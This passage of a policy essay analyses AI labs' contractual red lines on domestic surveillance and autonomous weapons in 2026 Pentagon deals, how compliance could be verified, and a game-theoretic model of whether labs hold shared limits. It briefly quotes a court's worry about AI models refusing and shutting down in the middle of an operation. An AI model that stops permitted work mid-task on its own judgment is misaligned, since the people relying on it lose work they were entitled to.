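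The March addition changed that for surveillance, and much of the criticism predates it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to the addition after a backlash but had not formally signed it as of March 3. The classified contract that The Intercept obtained is dated February 27, so it doesn't show what they signed later. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

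If the addition is in force as published, the two companies' surveillance terms are similar. OpenAI's clause is stricter about surveillance of small numbers of people and mentions purchased data in the contract itself. Anthropic's clause does not open by referring to applicable law, and it applies whatever the customer intends. OpenAI also wrote that the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This promise excludes the offices most likely to want the profiles, but it is not in the published clauses.

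OpenAI's terms on weapons are clearly weaker as written, and its third red line has the same defect. The company announced that it would not allow "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit, but the contract covers only decisions for which existing rules already require a person's approval. It would not cover a new scoring system if no existing rule required that approval.

It is unclear why the Department accepted the March clause, since Michael had wanted to collect public information in bulk. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon was ready to drop qualifiers such as "as appropriate" in the last hours of its negotiations with Anthropic, but the dispute still centered on bulk data on Americans. Three days later the Department agreed to name purchased data in OpenAI's contract. It may have thought that "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" left it enough room,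 or that it gave up little once the deal excluded the intelligence agencies. It may also have objected more to Anthropic than to the clause, which is how the California court saw the dispute. All three explanations fit the known facts, but only the first implies that OpenAI's clause is weak.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI agreed to supply models that rarely refuse requests. A contract version that the Pentagon released to The Intercept called for "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, that accepted a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Department agreed to remove it. A government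 lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Department now says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The February 27 contract also has a section headed "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted all of the section's text.

Even if OpenAI is right, the buyer still asked for a model that almost never refuses. A shared red line would need to cover requests like this one, because a lab could otherwise keep its prohibition in the contract while promising such a model in the same document.

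### What a common text would need

In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, warns that "regulation by contract" may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons. The location case supports her, since the same announced prohibition led to at least three different answers. Labs that wanted one answer would have to agree on the contract clause as well as the announcement.

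For surveillance, the clause should describe the act and avoid the word "mass". Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI over its deal, suggested a usable test when she objected to "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight", a statement that Ma (2026) quotes. Whether a court has approved is easier to establish than whether 400 people are a mass. A clause on these lines could read:

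> The customer shall not use the model to build or search profiles of people in its own country to watch them or single them out, wherever the data comes from, unless an independent court has authorized this for each person.

This clause would forbid the Pentagon office's project. "Whatever the origin" covers data bought or found in public. "People in its own country" protects visitors and foreign residents, and it would protect the French from a French ministry. The clause includes the purpose, "to watch them or single them out", because a uniform red line has to work for private customers too. Without that limit, it would prohibit ordinary advertising, credit checks and much social research. Advertisers could still dispute what counts as watching, and the labs would need to settle that before signing. The word "independent" matters in countries where judges approve whatever the police ask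 for.

A weapons clause should ask who approved the target:

> The customer shall not use the model to select people, or anything with people in it, for attack unless a human has approved that particular target.

The drone over the road would fail this test because switching it on approves no particular target, while a system that shoots down missiles would pass. A navy might object that the clause would also forbid automatic defense against crewed boats or aircraft. The labs would have to decide whether they want to forbid that, and Anthropic's reliability argument suggests that they should, at least for now.

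Both clauses need to apply even to uses the law permits. They should therefore omit "consistent with applicable laws" and "as appropriate", use "shall not" rather than "should not", and state that the prohibition overrides any permission for lawful uses. If the labs want to defer to legislation, they can specify what would lift the prohibition, such as a statute that expressly authorizes the use. A change in a department's own policy would then not be enough to lift it.

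Doubtful cases also need a procedure, since Michael was right that nobody can list every exception for three million people in advance. The customer could submit a planned use to the lab in writing before it starts, with a deadline for the answer, and every signatory could apply that answer to its own customers. This would avoid phone calls during an operation and keep the same words from coming to mean different things at different labs.

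Finally, the prohibition has to apply to every sale of the model, including resale. A cloud company or defense contractor that resells it should have to put the same clause in its own contracts, and the labs' ordinary commercial terms should contain it too. OpenAI's March language applies to the system that the Department uses, so a data broker could build the two million profiles with another company's model and sell the finished list to the Pentagon office without anyone violating it.

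## Can anyone check that the red lines are kept?

Suppose the labs adopt a clause that clearly forbids the Pentagon office from building its two million profiles, and the office builds them anyway. The clause matters only if someone can notice the profiling, recognize it as a breach and report it freely. That depends much less on the clause's wording than on where the model runs and who holds the records.

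| Means of checking | What it can detect | Who sees the result | Private company | Unclassified agency | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract terms** | Nothing without other evidence | The lab and the customer | Useful once the lab learns of a breach | Useful once the lab learns of a breach | The lab seldom learns of one |
| **Trained refusals** | Requests that look forbidden | The user | Works, and outsiders can test it | Works if the agency's version keeps the refusals | Works, but few people can test it |
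| **Automated monitoring** | Suspicious requests and patterns | Whoever holds the logs | Works | Works on the commercial version | Not for Anthropic; OpenAI says it can |
| **Cleared lab staff** | Misuse in projects they work on | Those staff and cleared colleagues | Not needed | Seldom needed | Possible, within secrecy rules |
| **Outside audit** | Whatever the records show | The auditor, and the public in summary | Feasible | Feasible | Needs auditors with clearance |
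| **Courts, press, public-records law** | Contract terms and some past uses, usually late | The public | Weak, since records law does not reach private contracts | Works best here | Partial, because of redactions |

### Contract terms

A contract term makes a prohibited use a breach, but the lab still has to discover that use. The term can help even if it only repeats the law. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), OpenAI could not normally sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the government had broken its agreement with OpenAI.

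Outsiders cannot predict the outcome of such a claim. Jack Poulson, who writes a newsletter, lists the Pentagon's awards to OpenAI and Anthropic among its "other transactions", flexible agreements that fall outside the usual purchasing rules. Lawfare, a national security law site, explains that the parties to these agreements negotiate both the limits and the procedure for disputes. Judging whether a red line is enforceable therefore requires knowing what kind of agreement contains it.

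The lab also has to be free to ask questions, and the Department of War held one such question against Anthropic. In his memorandum of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael complained that the company's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the Department's software vendors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Dario Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to it. If a remark to a vendor can help to get a company blacklisted, a lab will hesitate to ask how a customer uses its model, so the contract should state that it may ask.

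### Trained refusals

A refusal that a lab trains into a model remains in the model wherever it is deployed, including on a classified network. Anyone can test the public versions. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, the model declined.

Far fewer people can test a military version. Before the Department deploys a new Claude model, the Department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. However, it can presumably test its own copy before delivery, and the results should hold for some time because a deployed model does not change by itself.

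Models are poor at judging the purpose of a request when deciding whether to refuse it. A traffic planner might also ask where each phone in a city spends the night, and the Pentagon office could divide its project into a dozen requests that each look harmless. If the model does refuse, nobody but the user learns of the attempt.

The appeals court that upheld one of the two designations has given the Department a reason to dislike all refusals by AI models. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The California court had found a month earlier that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model. Both courts can be right, since a model may refuse in the middle of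 a task without any action by Anthropic. But the Department tests every model before using it and should catch most such refusals then.

### Automated monitoring

Anthropic monitors its commercial service in real time, so if a data broker used it to profile two million people, the company would have a fair chance of noticing.

A lab would have almost no way to check that the red lines are kept on the Department's systems. According to undisputed facts in the August 2026 order, Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or one of its main contractors, and afterward only responds to feedback and requests. It cannot see the prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records for them. It also cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down, and it has to train a complete replacement to update one. Its two limits there were therefore purely contractual.

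An unclassified agency can use either the commercial model or Claude Gov. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model, with its ordinary safeguards, but in August 2025 Anthropic also agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. If an agency switched to Claude Gov, Anthropic would presumably no longer be able to monitor its use, even if the agency handled no classified information.

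Anthropic can thus check whether the data broker follows the rule, but it has to trust the Pentagon, which has far more power over the people in the data. This difference would remain even if labs agreed on the same wording for all customers.

Anthropic benefited in court from being unable to see or interfere with the government's use of Claude. Michael had warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government backed away from that argument once it was clear that Anthropic had no such access. However, a lab that wants to verify that its red lines are kept needs at least some of that access.

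### OpenAI's cloud, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI says it has that kind of access. It wrote that running its models only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. It also puts staff with security clearance "in the loop". OpenAI contrasted this approach with that of labs that rely mainly on usage policies, a fair description of Anthropic's position on the Department's systems.

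Running a model in the cloud makes its use easier to check, because every request passes through servers that can log it. It does little to rule out a drone steered from a server.

It is still unknown how much OpenAI can see on a classified network. In its statement, the company does not specify who reads the classifiers' results or whether those results ever leave the network. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained confirm one part of OpenAI's account, since they allow its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The section on system oversight might answer the remaining questions, but it is redacted.

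Engineers at a command would see a lot, but their job under the contract is to help government employees install and use the system, not to inspect how they use it. An engineer who came across profiles of Americans would have to report people they work beside, and secrecy rules might well forbid telling anyone at OpenAI who lacked clearance. OpenAI also mentions cleared safety researchers, who would be better placed to act on such a report, but it doesn't say what they would be allowed to do with it.

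The classifiers could also cause a dispute if one blocked a lawful request, because the Department could complain that it had paid for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it has discretion over its safety software, but the clauses it published do not include that discretion, unless the mention of "well-established safety and oversight protocols" is meant to cover it.

Duffy makes a more basic criticism in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, so Duffy concludes that the company can enforce its limits only by leaving, and points out that Anthropic had also assumed it could leave freely. Amodei had offered to help the Department move smoothly to another supplier, but the government responded with a ban and a supply chain risk designation.

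"Only" is slightly too strong, because a classifier that blocks a request enforces the limit without the company having to leave. But Duffy is right about any misuse the classifier fails to recognize. The courts have since only partly reduced the penalty for leaving. The California court held that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but the appeals court's majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused the two uses.

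Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics who preferred Anthropic's terms cannot both distrust the government's reading of contracts and believe that Anthropic's restrictions would have held. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* replies that Anthropic wanted explicit bans because they leave less room for interpretation. That is a good reply about wording, but Mulligan has the stronger argument about checking, because Anthropic had no direct way to see whether the Department broke even a clear ban.

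### The strike on the school in Minab

A lab may know little about how its models are used. This became public after a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, killing at least 120 children. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

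In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He still thought nobody had violated Anthropic's policies, because its principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and he believed one had.

The Next Web objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. That is correct as a point about evidence. Amodei may well have had general grounds for his belief, such as how Maven is supposed to work, but he was only inferring what happened in Minab.

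Even a record of human approval would not by itself show how carefully an officer had reviewed a target. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably worked at the same time, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that at such speeds the human decision could become a "rubber stamp". To find out whether it had, a checker would need to know when each officer received a proposed target, when the officer approved it and what evidence was on the screen.

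The Pentagon was investigating the strike but had published no findings when the Senate Armed Services Committee took up the annual defense bill. Amnesty International USA reported that the committee's version would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings. Unlike Congress, a supplier cannot apply that sort of pressure.

### Auditors, reporters and courts

Just Security argued in February that a company would have "no practical way to audit compliance" once its model was part of classified work. That is probably true for a lab acting alone. But the cloud companies that test Claude for the Department are also outsiders, and they could in principle examine its usage logs as well as the model.

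Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that the public should rely on independent assessment. A cloud company that profits from the same contract as the lab also has a conflict, so an auditor should not profit from the contract.

For now the public depends largely on leaks and lawsuits. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude in the Iran strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Reporters hear about the uses that somebody is willing to discuss. A war involves thousands of potential sources, but a small domestic surveillance program might have a few dozen, all sworn to secrecy.

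Lawsuits produce better evidence, such as the emails between Amodei and Michael, but only when the parties are in a dispute. A lab and an agency that quietly agreed to ignore a red line would have no reason to sue each other.

In March The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language, and the company sent only links to Sam Altman's earlier statements. Public-records law can force disclosure without a public dispute, but it is slow. The Intercept's account of the July 2025 contracts appeared only in September, after a lawsuit, and the Pentagon's lawyer still could not say when the Pentagon would supply the final version of the disputed OpenAI document. Poulson reports that the administration has also been phasing out anonymous access to the federal procurement database, which had been the main public record of more than $100 billion in military AI contracts. The database's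 underlying data feed still worked when he wrote.

### What companies' own disclosures show

Labs could publish more without waiting for a lawsuit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such disclosure can serve as a check. It graded the 16 companies that had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments by the end of 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from those commitments, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to that date showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately assigned each of the 480 scores and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

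The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

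A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a lab has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. A point also doesn't prove that a company kept its promise in full. Some companies earned full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images although they produced neither. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

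The indicator closest to a red line is whether a company reports the uses it considers inappropriate. Every company except Apple earned that point, but the scores don't show whether any of them ever enforced its limits. More disclosure of the same kind would not help much. A lab can publish the results of a test it has run, but it can't publish a document showing that no customer secretly built two million profiles.

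Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the others. This is mildly encouraging for joint commitments. But the six members include the largest AI developers, which have the most staff to write reports, so membership itself may have made little difference.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also suggest that, six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they have done.

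### What a shared auditor would need to see

Labs with shared red lines could have one auditor check their compliance, using the same tests for every lab. Other industries have set up similar assessment schemes. For most customers, the auditor could use the lab's own records. A classified customer would not open its logs to a private auditor, but it could sign a statement covering the same points.

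| Question | What the auditor would see for other customers | What a classified customer could attest instead |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the customer agree to?** | The whole contract, with every exception and amendment | That its contract contains the shared clauses and no secret exception to them |
| **Does the model still refuse?** | Results of one set of test requests on every version the lab supplies | The refusal rate on the same requests for the version in use |
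| **Has anyone attempted a forbidden use?** | A sample of requests, flagged and unflagged, with names removed, and what the lab did about them | How many requests the software flagged, how many a reviewer read and how many broke the rule |
| **Did a person approve each target?** | Approval records, if the customer has any such system | The share of targets that a person approved, and the share approved in less than a set time |

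Much of the information needed for the last column already exists. Claude Gov records risk scores, and the Department already tests each model before using it. The official who signs the statement should not run the program, and an inspector with clearance should compare the statement with the logs. The inspector would also need to read some unflagged requests, because the software may have missed the worst ones. The auditor would then receive the totals and one of three findings: the customer kept the rule, broke it, or did not allow enough access to tell.

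The Department would probably object to answering any questions from a supplier. But if OpenAI describes its contract accurately, the Department has already accepted safety software that OpenAI runs and updates, as well as OpenAI staff in its commands. A signed statement twice a year would be less intrusive than either.

Finding an inspector whom the administration could not control would be harder. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, in January 2025. Staff of the congressional defense committees could do some of the work if the Department let them see the logs. If a customer refused to attest, the labs could at least publish the refusal. They would also need to agree beforehand how long to keep supplying a customer whose compliance nobody could confirm.

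## Do shared red lines survive competition between labs?

Suppose the labs have agreed on a clause and an auditor, and a government then offers one of them a large contract without the clause. If that lab signs, the others lose business and the government can still use AI in the way they refused to allow. Each lab therefore has to guess what its rivals will do before deciding. Game theory shows when such an agreement should hold, and the events of 2026 offer a rough test.

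### Two ways to lose an agreement

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, described the general problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), seven years before the dispute. They define a collective action problem as one in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. In their main example, one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and they all finish in about the same order as before, with more dangerous products.

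They write about investment in safety and hardly mention usage limits. But they count lost revenue among the costs of responsible development, as when a company declines to build a lucrative system such as facial recognition that could undermine civil liberties. A company that keeps to a red line gives up revenue in the same way.

Some of these problems are much harder to solve than others. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by dropping the line whatever its rivals do, so learning that they will hold the line gives it no reason to do the same. In an assurance game, also called a Stag Hunt, a lab prefers to hold the line if it is sure enough that the others will, and to drop it otherwise. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but not the other way round.

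"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five things that make cooperation more likely: more confidence that others will cooperate, a better result when everyone does, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees was an attempt to increase the labs' confidence that others would cooperate. It could work only if the labs were in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if the others do.

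### An invented contract

The numbers in this example are made up. A government has 180 to spend on AI, and three identical labs could supply it. If all three keep the red line, the government buys restricted models and each lab earns 60. If one lab drops it, that lab takes the whole 180 but loses *c* through staff who quit and damage to its reputation. If two labs drop it, they split the 180, and the third gets no contract and loses *p*, a penalty the government imposes.

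| Labs that drop the line | Each lab that drops it earns | Each lab that holds earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| One | 180 − *c* | 0 |
| Two | 90 − *c* | −*p* |
| All three | 60 − *c* | – |

An outcome is stable if no lab can gain by changing its own choice. It is stable for all labs to hold if 60 is at least 180 − *c*, so *c* must be at least 120. It is stable for all labs to drop if 60 − *c* is at least −*p*, so *c* can be at most 60 + *p*.

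If the penalty is 100, it is stable for all three labs to drop the line at any cost up to 160. Between 120 and 160, it is also stable for all three to hold it. At a cost of 140, each lab earns 60 if all three hold the line. If all three drop it, each loses 80, because the contract is worth less than the harm it does to the company. Yet no lab will go back to the line alone, since it would then lose 100.

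In this range, a lab's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose it expects the other two to act alike and gives a probability *q* that both will hold. Holding is worth 60*q* − 100(1 − *q*) to it, and dropping is worth 40*q* − 80(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is one half, so a lab will hold if it thinks its rivals are more likely than not to hold. A convincing public statement from them could be enough to persuade it to hold.

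Outside that range, such a statement achieves less:

| Cost of dropping the line (*c*), with a penalty of 100 | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 90 | All drop |
| 90 to 120 | All drop, or one lab sells alone while two hold |
| 120 to 160 | All hold, or all drop |
| Above 160 | All hold |

If a lab loses less than 90 by dropping the red line, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging good intentions will not help unless the payoffs change. A signed pledge might change them, because a lab that breaks a public promise to its competitors probably loses more than one that quietly revises its own policy. If signing raised that loss from 80 to 130, all the labs could hold the line. Parallel statements would presumably raise it by less.

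### Penalties, outsiders and open models

If the government cannot punish anyone, all labs dropping the red line is stable only up to a cost of 60, while all labs holding it still requires a cost of at least 120, so no cost makes both outcomes stable. This example is an assurance game only if the penalty is at least 60. The employees' argument that labs would stand firm if they knew where the others stood therefore depends on a customer that can punish a lab for holding out alone.

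Most private customers cannot do that, and their contracts are smaller. If a security firm offers 6 instead of 180, a lab whose cost exceeds 4 will refuse whatever its rivals do. A joint commitment covering every customer would therefore matter mostly for a few of them, chiefly governments. The labs would give up little by including the rest, but doing so would also change little, unless a lab objects so weakly to the use that it would sell to anyone.

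A larger penalty for refusing the government does not by itself break an agreement. The agreement is still stable if breaking it costs a lab at least 120, because the government needs a supplier and so punishes no one when every lab refuses. But the labs need more trust in each other. When breaking the agreement costs 140 and the penalty is 200, a lab has to be about 86% sure that its rivals will hold before it holds too, compared with 50% when the penalty was 100.

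In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues expected regulation to make cooperation between labs easier by discouraging carelessness. In 2026, however, the government was the customer, and it made it harder for labs to be cautious.

A fourth lab that has not joined the agreement and sells an equally good model without the line would take the whole 180. If one of the other three then drops the line, it shares the money with the outsider and gets 90 − *c*, so the three keep the line as long as the cost is at least 90. This threshold is lower than before because a lab gains less by defecting, but the agreement no longer prevents the use. A government that already has a supplier can also punish all three, in which case they keep the line only if the cost is at least 190.

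Much depends on how good the outsider's model is. If it can handle only 30 of the 180, the other three labs still earn 50 each by keeping to the agreement. A lab that defected would take the remaining 150, a gain of 100, so the agreement survives if defecting costs a lab at least 100. The agreement would still deny the government most of what it wanted.

An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, has a similar effect. The customer can use it without anyone's permission, so they will pay a lab only for what its model does better. Suppose this shrinks the pool from 180 to 60. A lab that defects alone would then earn 60 − *c*, compared with 20 if it holds, so holding is stable once the cost *c* reaches 40. The red line is easier to keep because breaking it earns less, but it also protects fewer people.

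How far this weakens the two red lines depends on the task. Hegseth wanted models no more than 30 days old, and a military that insists on the newest system will not settle for an older one it can download. Building profiles from purchased location records is less demanding. A data broker or a foreign interior ministry could probably do much of that work with an open model, such as Meta's Llama or one from a Chinese company like DeepSeek or Alibaba. A pledge by American labs would restrict those customers only where they need the best models or want the lab to run the service for them.

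Chinese labs affect the Pentagon's case less directly. They do not compete for its contracts, so they do not change what an American lab earns by defecting, but they do affect how hard the government is willing to push. Axios reported that defense officials found company limits especially objectionable during a technological race with China. In the example, that concern would mean a larger penalty.

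### How the labs came to sign

xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" by February 26. It resembled the weak outsider in the example, since Grok could not fully replace Claude. The Department knew it had a problem. A senior official said that there would "have to be an orderly replacement" if it dropped Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

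According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic at the February 24 meeting that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns, and that these vendors "would never hold any veto power". In an assurance game, a customer would want each lab to believe this. But two days later, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI had long objected to the same two uses. So either OpenAI had not yet told the Department, in which case Hegseth's remark may have been true, or Hegseth left the objection out.

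OpenAI was meanwhile asking for safeguards that Axios thought could meet the same resistance as Anthropic's terms. These requests evidently did not prevent a deal, which Altman announced on the night of February 27, hours after saying on television that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines.

The rest followed more slowly. In early March, the Pentagon began testing rival models with 25 of its "power users", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google's classified deal became public in late April, and the Pentagon eventually announced agreements with eight companies.

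Replacing Claude took longer than officials had planned. In March, insiders thought rival models could need months to come close to it for warfare (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Trump had allowed six months for the change, until the end of August. On September 10, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven targeting system had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

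Both men had reason to describe the change as painless, since Michael had written the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation and Palantir runs Maven. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less positive, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But that official blamed the Department's unclassified platform, which lacked agents and email integration, so the comparison is not really between models.

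If the switch went roughly as Michael described it, Anthropic's refusal delayed the Department by about half a year and did not prevent either use. During that time, the Department could buy from OpenAI and Google. If both had also refused, it would have had to rely on Grok in the spring, when a war in Iran was already under way. It might have accepted the two limits, or it might have tried to compel one of the labs under the Defense Production Act. The bargaining argument for joint refusal depends on the Department accepting the limits, and nobody has tested whether it would.

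### What Anthropic lost

The government meant to punish Anthropic for refusing. Before the deadline, a senior Pentagon official told Axios "we are going to make sure they pay a price" (Fortune, 2026). The ban as Hegseth first announced it could have reached much further than military contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the armed forces and had invested in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

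The largest figures are projections. Anthropic told the US District Court that if the full measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Department-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports a possible cost of $5 billion, based on court documents. The insiders who spoke to Axios expected tens of billions in lost contracts over the coming years. These estimates assumed that the blacklisting would last, but the court's injunction of March 26 suspended much of it.

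The documented effects were smaller. Several federal agencies cut off Claude within days. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", but that does not mean they left. Ten defense start-ups backed by J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defense work and began replacing it, the investment firm told CNBC (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Four trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), but gave no total.

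By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reported. Outsiders can't check this estimate, which comes from a litigant, but it may well be right, since a company knows which deals fell through.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full one after the designation, and by 47% in the third. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing.

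Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, so these figures do not rule out a loss of billions, but they do show that the penalty fell far short of crippling the company. The original contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, roughly 0.14 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The work that might have followed was worth more, but the contract at stake in February was tiny compared with the penalty.

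Refusing also benefited Anthropic. On February 28 Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store, according to LightSource. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* argued that the company's valuation depends on its reputation as the safe alternative, and that the refusal had won it favor among the technical staff all the labs compete to hire. Google, Microsoft and Amazon kept selling Claude to customers outside defense (Particle.news' *Pentagon Blacklists Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*). But Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors that the government's attitude could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported.

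### What signing cost the others

A lab's loss from dropping the line, *c* in the example, is harder to measure. Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI and Turner from Google, and BGR described "consternation within the firm" at OpenAI. Others may have left more quietly or turned down job offers, but two known resignations are not many for companies of that size.

The evidence on customers is even weaker. A download chart measures new installations over a short period, but it doesn't show how many people canceled ChatGPT, and large companies do not choose their suppliers in an app store. Anthropic's growth doesn't show which side lost more, either. Determining that would require quarterly AI revenue for OpenAI, Google and xAI as well, and a way to separate the effect of the dispute from other influences on sales, such as a rival's better coding tool.

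The July 2025 agreements were small enough that a modest loss of staff or reputation would have outweighed the money. If the labs had cared only about that money, all of them should have held to their red lines, but most signed. Either they expected to lose almost nothing by signing, or they were motivated by something larger than the contract, whether future military business, good relations with the administration, or fear of being treated like Anthropic.

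### How far one episode can test the theory

In reality, one lab held the line and was punished while the others sold. That would never happen among identical labs facing a penalty of 100, so the real labs evidently had different costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dropping the line costs three labs 20, 140 and 200. The first drops it whatever the others do and the last always holds, much as xAI and Anthropic did, so the middle lab's choice determines whether the last one holds alone.

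If the government punishes only a lone holder, the middle lab should hold too, because it earns nothing by holding and loses 50 by dropping the line. Two things could easily change its mind. It may fear that the government will punish every lab that refuses, which makes holding worth −100. Or it may get a contract that lets it tell its staff and customers that it kept its red lines. If that reduces its cost of signing from 140 to 80, it gains 10 by signing.

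OpenAI's conduct fits either explanation, as well as OpenAI's own account that it never dropped its red lines and obtained them in better form. Askell and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no "bright line" between keeping it and breaking it. The explanations call for different remedies. If labs signed out of fear, they need protection from punishment, but if loose wording made signing easy, a common clause would help more.

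The episode counts against the hope that labs need only know one another's positions, since Altman's statements did not keep the two companies together. It is much weaker evidence about joint commitments, because the labs had made none. xAI had already gone its own way, and Anthropic had three days between the ultimatum and the deadline. The two companies' leaders were also, as Axios noted, former colleagues turned fierce rivals, so the confidence that comes first on the 2019 list was probably scarce from the start.

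Labs can reassure one another by announcing their limits, but doing so may also lead the government to penalize them. The US District Court concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing it, and that a quiet refusal might not have drawn the same response. The government denied this, and the appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation.

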